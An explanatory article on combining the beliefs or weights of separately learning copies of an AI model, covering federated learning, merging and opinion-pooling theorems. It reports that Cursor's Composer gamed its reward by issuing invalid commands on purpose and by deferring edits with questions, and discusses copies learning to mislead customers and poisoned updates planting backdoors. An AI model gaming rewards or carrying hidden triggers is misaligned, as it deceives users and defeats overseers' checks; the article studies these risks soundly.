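# Combining what copies of an AI model learn from different data without changing their objectives

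## What is pooled when copies of a model learn separately

A developer can run copies of one trained AI model in many places at once. If the copies keep learning where they are used, each learns things the others don't, and the developer may want a single model that has learned all of it. Two bodies of research are relevant to building one. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied how to combine the probabilities of several experts, and machine-learning researchers have developed ways to combine the parameters of several neural networks. Combining the copies can also change what the resulting model pursues and what it refuses to do, and a developer who wanted only the knowledge may not notice.

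Suppose twenty copies of a model work for twenty organisations for a month. One drafts discharge letters at a hospital, another checks payments at a bank, and another maintains a retailer's website. At the end, the developer wants one improved model for everybody. The *base model* is the trained model that all twenty start from, and a *copy* is an instance of it that keeps learning from its own data. A *pooling rule* is a function that combines the beliefs, gradients, weights or outputs of several copies into one.

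In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) describe a related arrangement in which many units learn over a lifetime and exchange knowledge but stay separate. They count the diversity of the units as a benefit. The developer with twenty copies, however, has to settle the differences between them, because only one model will remain.

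### Weights, losses and beliefs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Each weight controls how strongly the activity of one unit influences another. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Training compares those probabilities with the text that came next. The *loss* measures how badly the model did, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

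The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. *Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a smaller and more specific body of data. If the base model has weights θ₀ and copy *i* ends the month with weights θᵢ, that copy's *update* is Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. The simplest way to pool twenty copies is to add the average of their updates to the base model, which gives θ₀ + (Δ₁ + … + Δ₂₀)/20.

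Theories of pooled belief use the vocabulary of Bayesian probability. Suppose the bank's copy, before seeing any of the bank's records, gives a probability of 0.2 that a payments library has a fault. This is its *prior*. It then finds a duplicated payment. The *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis, say 0.6 if the library has the fault and 0.1 if it does not. Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one. The products are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for a fault and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for no fault, so the *posterior* probability of a fault is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 0.6. The retailer's copy starts from the same prior, sees different evidence and arrives at a different posterior.

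Gradient training does not carry out this calculation explicitly, and a network's probabilities can differ greatly from the result. The rule is still useful as a standard, because we can compare the pooled model with what a single observer would have concluded from all twenty bodies of evidence.

### Four things a developer can pool

Pooling the copies' probabilities requires sharing the least. The developer puts the same question to all twenty copies and combines their answers, without changing any weights. Each organisation exposes only its copy's answers, though these can still reveal confidential information, as when a bank's copy gives an unusually high probability that a merger will close. All twenty copies must stay in service, and every question takes twenty runs. The combined answers are better, but the developer does not yet have a better model.

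Copies can pool gradients or updates while they are still learning. Each copy computes a change from its local data and sends it to a central server, which averages the changes, applies the result to a shared model and sends that model back for another round. This is *federated learning*, in which many participants train one model by sending updates while keeping their data. Soltoggio and colleagues say its main aims are less data transfer and more privacy, and note that companies have used it to comply with privacy rules. The privacy is only partial, because someone who holds an update can sometimes reconstruct part of the data it was computed from. Each round also requires sending a message that may be as long as the list of weights, and the developer has to set up the whole process before the month begins.

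If the developer collects finished weights, it can wait until training ends to combine them. *Merging* means combining the weights of separately fine-tuned copies without further training, so it needs one transfer per copy and very little computation. Sharing a copy's weights exposes at least as much as sharing its final update, since anyone who also has the base model can subtract it to recover the update, and anyone with the copy's weights can run the copy and query it as often as they like. The merged model may perform poorly, because nothing has kept the copies compatible during the month and no one has trained or used the averaged weights.

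Outputs or data are the fullest record the developer can pool. The developer collects either the raw sessions or the answers and notes that the copies wrote, then trains one model on that text. This requires a new training run, and it reveals the most because raw sessions contain the organisations' documents. But people can read and filter the text before a model learns from it, which they can't do in the same way with a list of several billion weight changes.

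### Beliefs and objectives share the same weights

A belief is about how things are, while an *objective* is what a model is trained or disposed to pursue, including what it refuses to do. Two copies may give the same probability that a payment is fraudulent, but one stops the payment while the other lets it through because its client rewards speed. If the copies disagreed about the probability, their evidence could resolve the disagreement, but evidence about fraud can't determine whether to favour caution or speed. A rule that averages the two copies would set the balance between caution and speed by arithmetic.

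A neural network doesn't store beliefs and objectives separately, which makes it hard to pool the beliefs while leaving the objectives unchanged. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an account of the problem for general readers, contrasts the brain, which divides learning among several systems, with artificial networks, which spread stored information across the whole network. A gradient step changes whichever weights lower the loss, whether they help the model predict a fact or dispose it to act in some way. The update that comes back from the bank therefore contains changes to both beliefs and objectives, in unknown proportions.

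### Three ways pooling can corrupt an objective

The procedure may optimise a target that nobody chose, even when the participants are honest and the base model is well behaved. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has documented two instances. It trains its coding model, Composer, by *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. The engineers then counted invalid commands as failures. In the other instance, part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions.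 Without a correction, its rate of editing would have dropped steeply.

Training taught Composer to estimate which tasks it would fail, which was useful, but tied that estimate to a habit nobody wanted. Jackson and colleagues argue that live use also makes such tricks harder to get away with, because real users complain where a simulated test would just record a higher score. This is a fair point about tricks that users notice, but in the editing case the engineers caught the problem because they were monitoring the metric that changed. Averaging can also produce a target nobody chose, through *client drift*, in which each copy moves towards the optimum for its own data.

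A developer may also average in copies whose objectives have already changed. For example, a sales firm's copy may have learned over the month to tell customers whatever closes the sale. A plain average of twenty copies keeps one twentieth of that change in the weights if no other copy shares it, but keeps all of it if all twenty organisations reward the same habit, and the copies' agreement may then look like confirmation. Even the effect of the diluted change is hard to predict. It may be invisible or considerable, because behaviour does not vary in proportion to weights.

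Finally, someone may deliberately introduce a *poisoned update*, which is an update, or the data behind it, designed to cause unwanted behaviour in the pooled model. Accidental changes have no particular tendency to survive averaging or stay hidden from tests, but an attacker can design a change that does both. Correcting the reward, as Cursor did, would not stop an attacker, and a check of average behaviour across the twenty copies could easily miss the attack.

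### Daily updates from millions of sessions

In *continual learning*, a model keeps learning from new experience without starting afresh. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes that many proposals for regulating AI assume that a company trains a model, checks it and then deploys it. He asks what becomes of those checks if the base model changes every day based on millions of sessions, and says he would prefer periodic inspections. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the train, check and deploy sequence for an imaginary coding assistant. The developer freezes the weights, evaluates them, and leaves users with the same frozen model for months. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, also points out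 that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model.

Patel also asks how a developer that combines lessons from many users would stop some of them from injecting a malicious inclination or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. Patel mentions little research on how to guarantee good behaviour under constant weight updates. Work on federated learning and merging covers parts of that question, mostly for smaller models and for other reasons.

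Patel writes that pooling many users' weight forks back into the main model may be technically harder than updating one user's weights, but expects developers to solve the problem eventually. The essay does not explain why pooling would be harder. One reason is that a pooled update has to reconcile many users' data, rather than fit one user's, and still preserve the base model.

Commercial pressure may bring pooling on before the methods are ready. Patel predicts that labs will subsidise customers who let models train on their sessions, or deny the best models to those who refuse, and that they will release strong models sooner to avoid losing months of experience. Computing costs may also favour sharing weights. By Patel's rough estimate, hardware serves a model such as DeepSeek V3 efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences at once from the same weights, and serving a single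 user with private weights might be a hundred or more times less efficient. A large company could afford its own fork, but smaller customers would do better to share one. All of this is a forecast, and it depends on models updating their weights from everyday use.

### How far deployed models learn today

Most copies of AI models do not yet learn separately. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models as "largely static" after deployment, with knowledge that ends at a fixed date. One obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, the sudden loss of old knowledge when training on new material overwrites the weights that held it. Trust is another, according to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, because a company would need good answers on privacy, poisoning, auditing and rollback before it allowed routine weight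 updates.

Deployed models do keep notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes an agent as having weights θ and a stored state *s* outside them, such as a memory file, and experience can change either. With frozen weights, a round of learning takes (θ, *s*ₙ) to (θ, *s*ₙ₊₁). Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version for its Claude models, in which agents keep memories as files and several agents can share a store. A log records which session each memory came from, and developers can return to an earlier version. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a feature called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions on a schedule, finds patterns across agents and rewrites the shared memory, with human approval if the developer wants it. This already pools what agents learn, through their outputs rather than their weights. Mistakes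 are much easier to fix this way, because a developer can find a bad note and delete it.

Sources disagree about whether notes are enough. Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone to a line of students who have never played, each of whom reads the notes left by earlier students and then tries to perform. Patel argues that no quantity of notes would make the last student proficient at the first attempt. *When Memories Get Good*, by contrast, argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

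*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) gives some support to the case for notes. The researchers ran a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, through 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task. Without learning, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its earlier attempts as text in the *context*, the material a model reads before it answers, raised this to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%.

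The weight updates added only a small extra gain, but they also changed how the model behaved. With replay alone, the model looked things up less often, but it also frequently skipped inspecting and verifying the task in hand. The weight updates helped to restore those checks. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite a contrary result from *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), which found weight updates superior on an adversarial instruction-following task. No environment in the November experiment supplied more than 44 tasks, so it hardly tests Patel's claim about skills that take months to acquire.

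A few companies do train weights on live use, and Cursor is the clearest case. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current version of Composer, turn the users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, test the result and release it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, this raised the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. ZenML reports that the commerce company Shopify also trains its own model on production experience, at 96% lower cost than a leading general model and with equal or better quality on one task.

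Cursor avoids the hardest part of the running case, which is reconciling twenty diverging sets of weights. All of its users work with the same version of the model, and the company pools their data. That could change, since Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes another way to avoid divergence, in which the model extracts general lessons from deployment sessions and the developer trains them into the weights, then deploys the improved model and repeats the process.

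Large general models learn from use mostly through periodic retraining on past conversations, and the customer's contract matters as much as the method. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Business customers' data is excluded by default, so under those terms each of the twenty organisations would have to opt in before the developer could train on anything that organisation's copy had seen.

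## Choosing between linear and geometric averages of beliefs

A developer that is not allowed to train on the data the organisations' copies have seen may still be able to ask those copies for their probabilities and combine them. The two standard methods are arithmetic and geometric averaging. They often give similar numbers, but they respond differently to new evidence and to how a question divides up the possibilities.

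Suppose two copies investigate the same outage at the bank, using the same logs. They consider three possible causes, or *states*, of which exactly one is true: a software bug, a failed disk or an expired security certificate. Copy 1 gives these causes probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and copy 2 gives them (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The copies agree only on the probability of the bug, and the developer trusts them equally.

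The *linear pool* is a weighted arithmetic average. For any event A, meaning any set of states, it gives

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

where Pᵢ(A) is copy *i*'s probability for A and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. For the outage it gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

The *geometric pool*, also called the logarithmic pool, works on single states. It raises each copy's probability for a state *s* to the power of that copy's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them:

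P(s) = c · P₁(s)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(s)^wₙ

The constant *c* makes the probabilities sum to one. With two equal weights, each power is a square root, which gives √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2 and √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2. Dividing by their sum, 0.9, gives probabilities of 0.556 for the bug and 0.222 each for the disk and the certificate. The bug's probability rises because the copies disagree about the disk and the certificate, and the geometric average of two unequal numbers is lower than their arithmetic average, so those two causes lose probability.

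An engineer now confirms that the certificate was valid. If the developer has already pooled the copies' beliefs linearly, the bug's probability rises to 0.5/0.75 = 0.667. If each copy updates on this before pooling, copy 1 moves to 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and copy 2 to 0.5/0.6 = 0.833, and their average is 0.694. The geometric pool gives the same answer whether the copies update before or after pooling.

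| Probability that a bug caused the outage | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.500 | 0.556 |
| Pool, then rule out the certificate | 0.667 | 0.714 |
| Rule out the certificate, then pool | 0.694 | 0.714 |
| Before the news, with disk and certificate treated as one cause | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The last row shows the geometric pool's own weakness. Its probability for the bug falls from 0.556 to 0.5 when the developer stops distinguishing between the other two causes, although nobody has learned anything new.

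### Five requirements for a pool

Theorists usually compare pools by stating requirements, or *axioms*, and proving which pools meet them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews the main axioms. Below, F(P₁, …, Pₙ) stands for the pooled probabilities.

- *Eventwise independence*: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the copies' probabilities for that event. For each A there is a function D_A such that F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(A) = D_A(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)).
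- *Marginalisation*: merging states before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. If P|C is P restricted to a coarser set of events C, then F(P₁|C, …, Pₙ|C) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)|C. McConway proved in 1981 that this is equivalent to eventwise independence.
- *Unanimity preservation*: if all the copies hold the same probabilities, so does the pool, or F(P, …, P) = P. A stronger, local version applies to single events: if every copy gives A the same probability, the pool does too, however much they disagree elsewhere.
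- *External Bayesianity*: pooling and then learning gives the same result as learning and then pooling. Let L(s) be the likelihood of the new evidence in state *s*, and let Pᴸ be P after Bayes's rule, so that Pᴸ(s) is proportional to P(s)L(s). Then F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ.
- *Preservation of probabilistic independence*: if every copy treats A and B as unrelated, so that Pᵢ(A and B) = Pᵢ(A)Pᵢ(B), then the pooled probabilities also satisfy P(A and B) = P(A)P(B).

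### What the linear pool gains and gives up

Aczél and Wagner in 1980, and McConway a year later, proved that with three or more states the linear pools are the only ones that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. The proof rests on the fact that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. Let *a* be the list of the copies' probabilities for the disk and *b* the list for the certificate. The copies then give "disk or certificate" the probabilities *a* + *b*, and the pooled probabilities must add up in the same way:

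D(a + b) = D(a) + D(b)

Each event may at first have its own function D. If every copy assigns the certificate zero probability, the pool must do the same, and the equation then implies that "disk or certificate" and "disk" have the same function. Repeating this step across overlapping events shows that all events share one function. A function that turns sums into sums and stays between zero and one must be a weighted sum of the copies' probabilities, and unanimity makes the weights add up to one. With only two states, two exclusive events leave no room for a third, and some non-linear rules also satisfy the conditions.

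This result is a problem for a developer whose copies have specialised, and who might want to trust one copy about disks and another about certificates. Dietrich and List point out that weights that vary by event can produce numbers that are not probabilities. If copy 1 alone decides the disk and copy 2 alone the certificate, the numbers for the three causes add up to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 instead of 1.

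The linear pool's other problem is the gap between 0.667 and 0.694. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, reproduce a 1964 theorem by Madansky that says when such a gap appears. Give two copies the weights λ and 1 − λ, and let E be the evidence and X the event of interest. The two orders agree only if

λ(1 − λ) · [P₂(E) − P₁(E)] · [P₁(X and E)P₂(E) − P₂(X and E)P₁(E)] = 0

One of the factors has to be zero, so either one copy has all the weight (a "dictator"), the copies gave the evidence the same probability, or they agree about X once they have the evidence. In the outage, the copies had assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the certificate being valid, and they still disagree about the bug after learning that it was.

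Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) combine the two theorems in *Groupthink* to show that any rule that satisfies eventwise independence and commutes with learning must be a dictatorship. So if the developer wants a pool that draws on more than one copy, its result must depend on how the question divides up the states, on the order of pooling and learning, or on both.

### Why commuting with evidence leads to the geometric pool

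The geometric pool satisfies external Bayesianity because its weights sum to one. Shared evidence multiplies every copy's probability for a state s by L(s), apart from rescaling. The weighted product therefore gains a factor of L(s) raised to the power w₁ + … + wₙ, which equals L(s). *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) notes that this equality fails for any other total. If both copies had a weight of one, evidence that should halve the odds of a bug would cut them to a quarter.

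Proving that the geometric pool is the only externally Bayesian formula takes further assumptions. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved it under certain regularity conditions. The important one is that a state's pooled probability, before rescaling, depends only on the copies' probabilities for that state. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described the whole class of externally Bayesian pools, which includes some whose weights change with the copies' opinions. In these pools, the weights must be the same for any two sets of opinions if shared evidence could turn one set into the other. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions that leave only pools with fixed weights technical and not very compelling in themselves.

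*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) derives the geometric pool from assumptions that are easier to judge. The evidence is now only that some event is true, as when the engineer rules out the certificate. Dietrich assumes that every set of opinions leaves at least one state that all the copies consider possible. With three or more states, a rule then commutes with learning, preserves unanimity and is continuous if and only if it is geometric. (A rule is continuous if small changes in the copies' opinions make only small changes in the pool.) Russell and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result, which requires the rule to treat all states alike rather than to preserve unanimity, and which lets the weights sum to something other than one.

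Both proofs work with ratios. Learning that the cause is either the bug or the disk doesn't change the ratio between those two probabilities, in any copy or in the pool. The pooled ratio can therefore depend only on the copies' ratios. The bug-to-disk ratio times the disk-to-certificate ratio equals the bug-to-certificate ratio, so pooling a product of ratios must give the product of the pooled ratios. The only continuous functions that do this multiply powers of the copies' ratios, and unanimity requires the exponents to sum to one. In the outage, the copies' bug-to-disk ratios are 1.25 and 5, and the pooled ratio is √(1.25 × 5) = 2.5 both before and after the copies learn that the cause is one of those two.

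Besides the chaining, the theorem needs a third state because with only two, learning that an event is true either tells the copies nothing or settles the question, so linear pools pass as well. A developer that tests its pooling rule only by revealing the answers to yes-or-no questions would never see the difference between linear and geometric pools. Evidence that shifts the odds without settling the question would reveal it.

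### What it costs when order matters

One drawback of the linear pool is that whoever controls the timing of information can influence the result. Suppose the bank reverts its software if the probability of a bug exceeds 0.68. An engineer who wants to prevent a reversion can hold back the news about the certificate until the copies' beliefs have been pooled, and one who wants the software reverted can release it earlier. Dietrich and List add that such a person may mean well and only want to improve the group's opinion. Even then, the developer would have to decide which order was right.

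Russell and colleagues describe a more dramatic problem, a sure loss. Half the board of an imaginary company, Acme, gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other half believes the reverse. Everyone considers the two outcomes independent, and the company bets according to the members' average probability. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member gives that outcome a 5/9 chance, which makes the bet worth about $20,560, so Acme buys it.

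Suppose the anvil factory fails. The broker then offers a second bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The members' average probability for that is 1/2, so the bet looks worth $18,500 and Acme buys again. Acme has now paid $38,000 and will receive $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory fails, so the broker gains $1,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered the opposite bet and gained the same amount. Acme's averages had at first implied a probability of only 4/9 that the balloon factory would fail if the anvil factory did. Using that probability, Acme would have refused the second bet.

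The inconsistency behind the loss also affects ordinary planning, so it matters even though a pooled model may never meet such a broker. A model that pools beliefs again after each piece of news can drop a plan just because foreseeable news arrived. Dietrich argues similarly that groups can't form and carry out stable plans if their beliefs don't follow Bayes's rule.

Defenders of linear pools can reasonably reply that the weights should change with the evidence too. Elkin and Pettigrew present a 1968 result of Raiffa's showing that the order of pooling and updating stops mattering if each copy's weight changes in proportion to the probability it had given to the evidence. Copy 1's new weight is then (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6, and updating before pooling gives 0.6 × 0.556 + 0.4 × 0.833 = 0.667, the same as pooling first. The change is also fair, since copy 1 had made the better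 prediction about the certificate. The drawback is that the developer must record the probability every copy gave to the evidence before it arrived. The copies' current beliefs are not enough, because, as Dietrich notes, linear rules whose weights depend only on those beliefs still break Bayes's rule unless one member gets all the weight.

Another reply is that the test is unfair. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports an objection by Lindley and by Genest and Zidek that a combined distribution is nobody's belief and need not behave like one person's. This objection is convincing when the developer only wants to summarise what its copies think, but much weaker when the pooled probabilities will guide a single model that keeps acting and learning.

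### Overruling what every copy agrees on

The geometric pool protects Acme, but it also leads Acme to decline the first bet, which every member of the board wanted to accept. The pool gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2 and the bet is worth only $18,500. The pool also departs from a shared view in the outage, where both copies give the bug a probability of 0.5 but the pool gives it 0.556.

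Russell and colleagues prove that no pooling rule can treat all members alike, treat all states alike, preserve any probability on which all members agree, and give the same result whether members learn before or after pooling. Suppose two members assign probabilities (1/7, 4/7, 2/7) and (4/7, 1/7, 2/7) to three states. They agree on state 3, so it must get 2/7, and by symmetry the first two states get 5/14 each. If both members then learn that state 1 is false, their probabilities for states 2 and 3 become (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), and symmetry requires a pooled probability of 1/2 for each. But applying Bayes's rule to the earlier pool gives state 2 a probability of 5/9.

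How serious this is depends on how important it is for a pool to preserve its members' agreement. Elkin and Pettigrew use a theorem of Mongin's to show that, if the members value the outcomes alike, only linear pools never reverse a preference that every member shares. Dietrich replies that unanimity can be "spurious". Acme's two factions both arrive at 5/9, but one mostly expects only the anvils to succeed and the other mostly expects only the balloons to, so each thinks the other reached the right number by accident. It is hard to see why a pool should preserve a number that its members reach for contradictory reasons, but a developer that overrules all of its copies should at least know that it is doing so.

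Another argument for the linear pool concerns accuracy. According to a theorem of Pettigrew's in the same book, for any pool that isn't linear, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate, on a broad class of measures. In the outage example, each copy expects the linear pool's loss to be 0.096 higher than its own, and the geometric pool's loss to be 0.103 higher. But the copies' expectations may be wrong. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites empirical work in which geometric pooling performed very well on real forecasts.

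### What it costs when the division into states matters

The geometric pool depends on how the states are listed, so whoever writes the list can change the result. Suppose someone splits the bug into two kinds, and the copies disagree about them as they did about the disk and the certificate, with one copy assigning probabilities of (0.4, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.4). The geometric means for the four states are now all 0.2, and the total probability of a bug falls from 0.556 to 0.5. A linear pool would give 0.5 both before and after the split. Dietrich and List count this protection against "agenda manipulation" as one of the main practical arguments for eventwise independence.

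A language model's vocabulary provides a fixed list of states for the next word, but not for whole answers. The same answer can be worded as many different strings, and its probability is the sum of theirs. If the copies prefer different wordings of the same answer, a geometric pool over strings will shift probability from that answer to a rival with one standard wording. The developer can avoid this by grouping equivalent wordings before pooling, but then has to decide which differences in wording matter.

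Some writers attribute the problem to merging states rather than to the pooling rule. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* discusses a three-outcome example by Alex Mennen with the same pattern as the outage. It argues that the strength of evidence for a merged outcome isn't fixed, because it depends on how probable the parts were beforehand. Given that the cause was "disk or certificate", copy 1 would have assigned probability 0.8 to a valid certificate and copy 2 would have assigned 0.2, so the engineer's news is different evidence for each copy once those causes are merged. Mennen replies in the comments that the mismatch comes entirely from the experts' different beliefs about the merged outcomes, which the coarse calculation discards. Both explanations suggest pooling at the finest level that matters and merging afterwards.

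Dietrich offers two other defences. The first is that an ideally rational agent would have one fixed and maximally detailed list of states, so the problem would never arise. The second is that real people, who have no such list, change their probabilities when someone points out new possibilities, so a linear average of those probabilities changes too. The second defence probably applies to language models, whose answers can vary with the options in the question. It weakens the case for linear pools but doesn't remove it, because a linear pool adds no instability of its own.

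### Independence and extreme opinions

The remaining axiom, that the pool should preserve any independence all members agree on, does little to settle the choice. Everyone at Acme considers the two factories independent, but the linear pool gives each factory a 1/2 chance of success and joint success a 2/9 chance, when independence would require 1/4. The geometric pool gives exactly 1/4. But Russell and colleagues cite a result from *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis* (Genest and Wagner, 1987) that the geometric pool can guarantee this only when there are at most four states. With more than four, both pools fail the axiom unless one member is a dictator.

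It isn't clear that pooling should have to preserve independence that everyone agrees on. On a fair die, rolling an even number is independent of rolling a multiple of three. Someone who thinks the die is loaded might also happen to consider them independent, and, as Wagner has argued, nothing important is lost if the pooled beliefs make them dependent. Elkin and Pettigrew disagree, and describe two people who pool their opinions about a coin and the weather linearly and then sell a bookmaker four bets for $947.50, one of which is certain to pay $1,000. But these people price two of the bets from the pooled joint probabilities and the other two by multiplying the separate probabilities for the coin and the weather, as if the two were independent. If they had used the joint probabilities for all four, they would have charged $1,000 and lost nothing.

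The pools' treatment of extreme opinions makes a larger practical difference. If one copy gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5, the linear pool gives about 0.25 and the geometric pool about 0.03. If any copy gives a state zero probability, the geometric pool does too, whatever probabilities the other copies give. This is right if the copy has proof but dangerous if it is overconfident. The geometric pool also gives a copy a reason to exaggerate. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that externally Bayesian pools that treat members alike and meet some mild conditions can be manipulated through false reports. Under the geometric pool, a copy therefore can't gain from the timing of evidence but can still gain by misreporting its beliefs.

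Whether the copies have seen the same evidence matters more than the considerations above. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the geometric pool as averaging the forecasters' evidence. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), that average is exactly right in several cases, including when two reports repeat the same evidence. The two copies at the bank come close to this case because they read the same logs. If they had read different logs, each would hold private evidence, and averaging it would waste some of what they had learned.

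## Pooling beliefs formed on different data

Copies that work in different places usually collect different evidence, and a pooled belief should add up that evidence instead of averaging it. In the earlier example, the base model gave a probability of 0.2 to a fault in a payments library. Suppose the bank's copy finds a duplicated payment, the retailer's copy finds an order that a customer paid for twice, and each finding is four times as likely if the library has the fault as if it does not. Each copy moves from odds of 1:4 to even odds and reports 0.5. The linear and geometric pools both give 0.5 as well. But an observer with both findings would multiply the odds by four twice, which gives 4:1, or a probability of 0.8.

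If both copies had read the same record, 0.5 would be right. Their reports are identical in the two cases, so a pooling rule that uses only the reports must get one case wrong. Bara (2026) proves a general version of this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. The developer therefore also needs to know something about where the beliefs came from.

### Why agreement no longer settles the matter

Unanimity preservation is compelling when everyone has the same information, but not when people have private information. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who each start from a much lower prior and reach a probability of 0.9 on separate evidence. Together they know more than any one of them, so the pooled probability should exceed 0.9.

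The pooled probability can even be lower than the one all members agree on. Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, considers a group whose members all give a hypothesis a probability of 0.7. If two members started from 0.5, both found evidence for the hypothesis, and the pooled probability should be about 0.84. If they started from 0.9, both found evidence against it, and the pooled probability should be about 0.38.

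External Bayesianity fails for a related reason. It assumes that everyone learns the same item of evidence, with likelihood L. When *n* copies privately learn *n* different items with the same likelihood, the group's evidence has likelihood Lⁿ. An externally Bayesian pool would still apply L only once, so it gives 0.5 for the library.

### Deriving the multiplicative pool

Let p be the base model's probabilities and Eᵢ the private evidence of copy *i*. Assume that the items of evidence are independent given each state, so that once the true state is known, one copy's evidence tells you nothing about another's. Bayes's rule then gives

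P(s) ∝ p(s) · Pr(E₁|s) · … · Pr(Eₙ|s)

where ∝ means "proportional to". For each copy, Bayes's rule also makes Pr(Eᵢ|s) proportional to Pᵢ(s)/p(s), the factor by which the copy's belief in s has changed. Substituting this gives the *multiplicative pool*:

P(s) ∝ p(s) · [P₁(s)/p(s)] · … · [Pₙ(s)/p(s)]

For the library, the product is 0.5 × 0.5/0.2 = 1.25 for a fault and 0.5 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.3125 for no fault. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a 0.8 probability of a fault.

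The evidence itself no longer appears in the formula. As Dietrich emphasises, the members only have to submit what they believed before and after seeing their evidence, so the bank need not show anyone its payment records. It may seem odd that, for the same reports, a higher prior lowers the result. Two reports of 0.5 give 0.9 if the prior was 0.1, and 0.1 if the prior was 0.9. This is because a member who reports 0.5 has seen evidence for the claim if the prior was 0.1, but evidence against it if the prior was 0.9.

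Human groups often can't use the formula because their members never agreed on a prior or no longer remember it. A developer still has the base model and can get the prior by asking it the question. If some copies started from a different version, the developer has to divide each copy's belief by that copy's own prior and choose a prior for the group. Dietrich suggests a geometric pool of the members' priors, which is reasonable because the priors reflect shared information.

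Leaving out the division by the prior is an easy mistake. *Every pooling rule has its world* notes that a plain product of two reports counts the prior twice unless the prior is 1/2. For the library, the plain product gives 0.5, and it would still give 0.5 if ten copies had independent findings. Wu, Imbiriba and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors*, prove that the gap between the plain product and the corrected formula grows with the number of participants and vanishes as the prior becomes uninformative. In one experiment, they divided 1,000 synthetic data points among several classifiers. When the classifiers' shared prior was far from the true frequencies, the plain product lost accuracy and the corrected formula stayed much more accurate.

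### Individualwise Bayesianity and the uniqueness proof

Dietrich and List reach the same family of rules from an axiom. *Individualwise Bayesianity* requires that it make no difference whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards:

F(P₁, …, Pᵢᴸ, …, Pₙ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ

They prove that, when no one gives any state zero probability, the only pools that satisfy this condition have the form P ∝ P₀ · P₁ · … · Pₙ, for some fixed P₀. These pools satisfy it because multiplying one factor by L multiplies the whole product by L.

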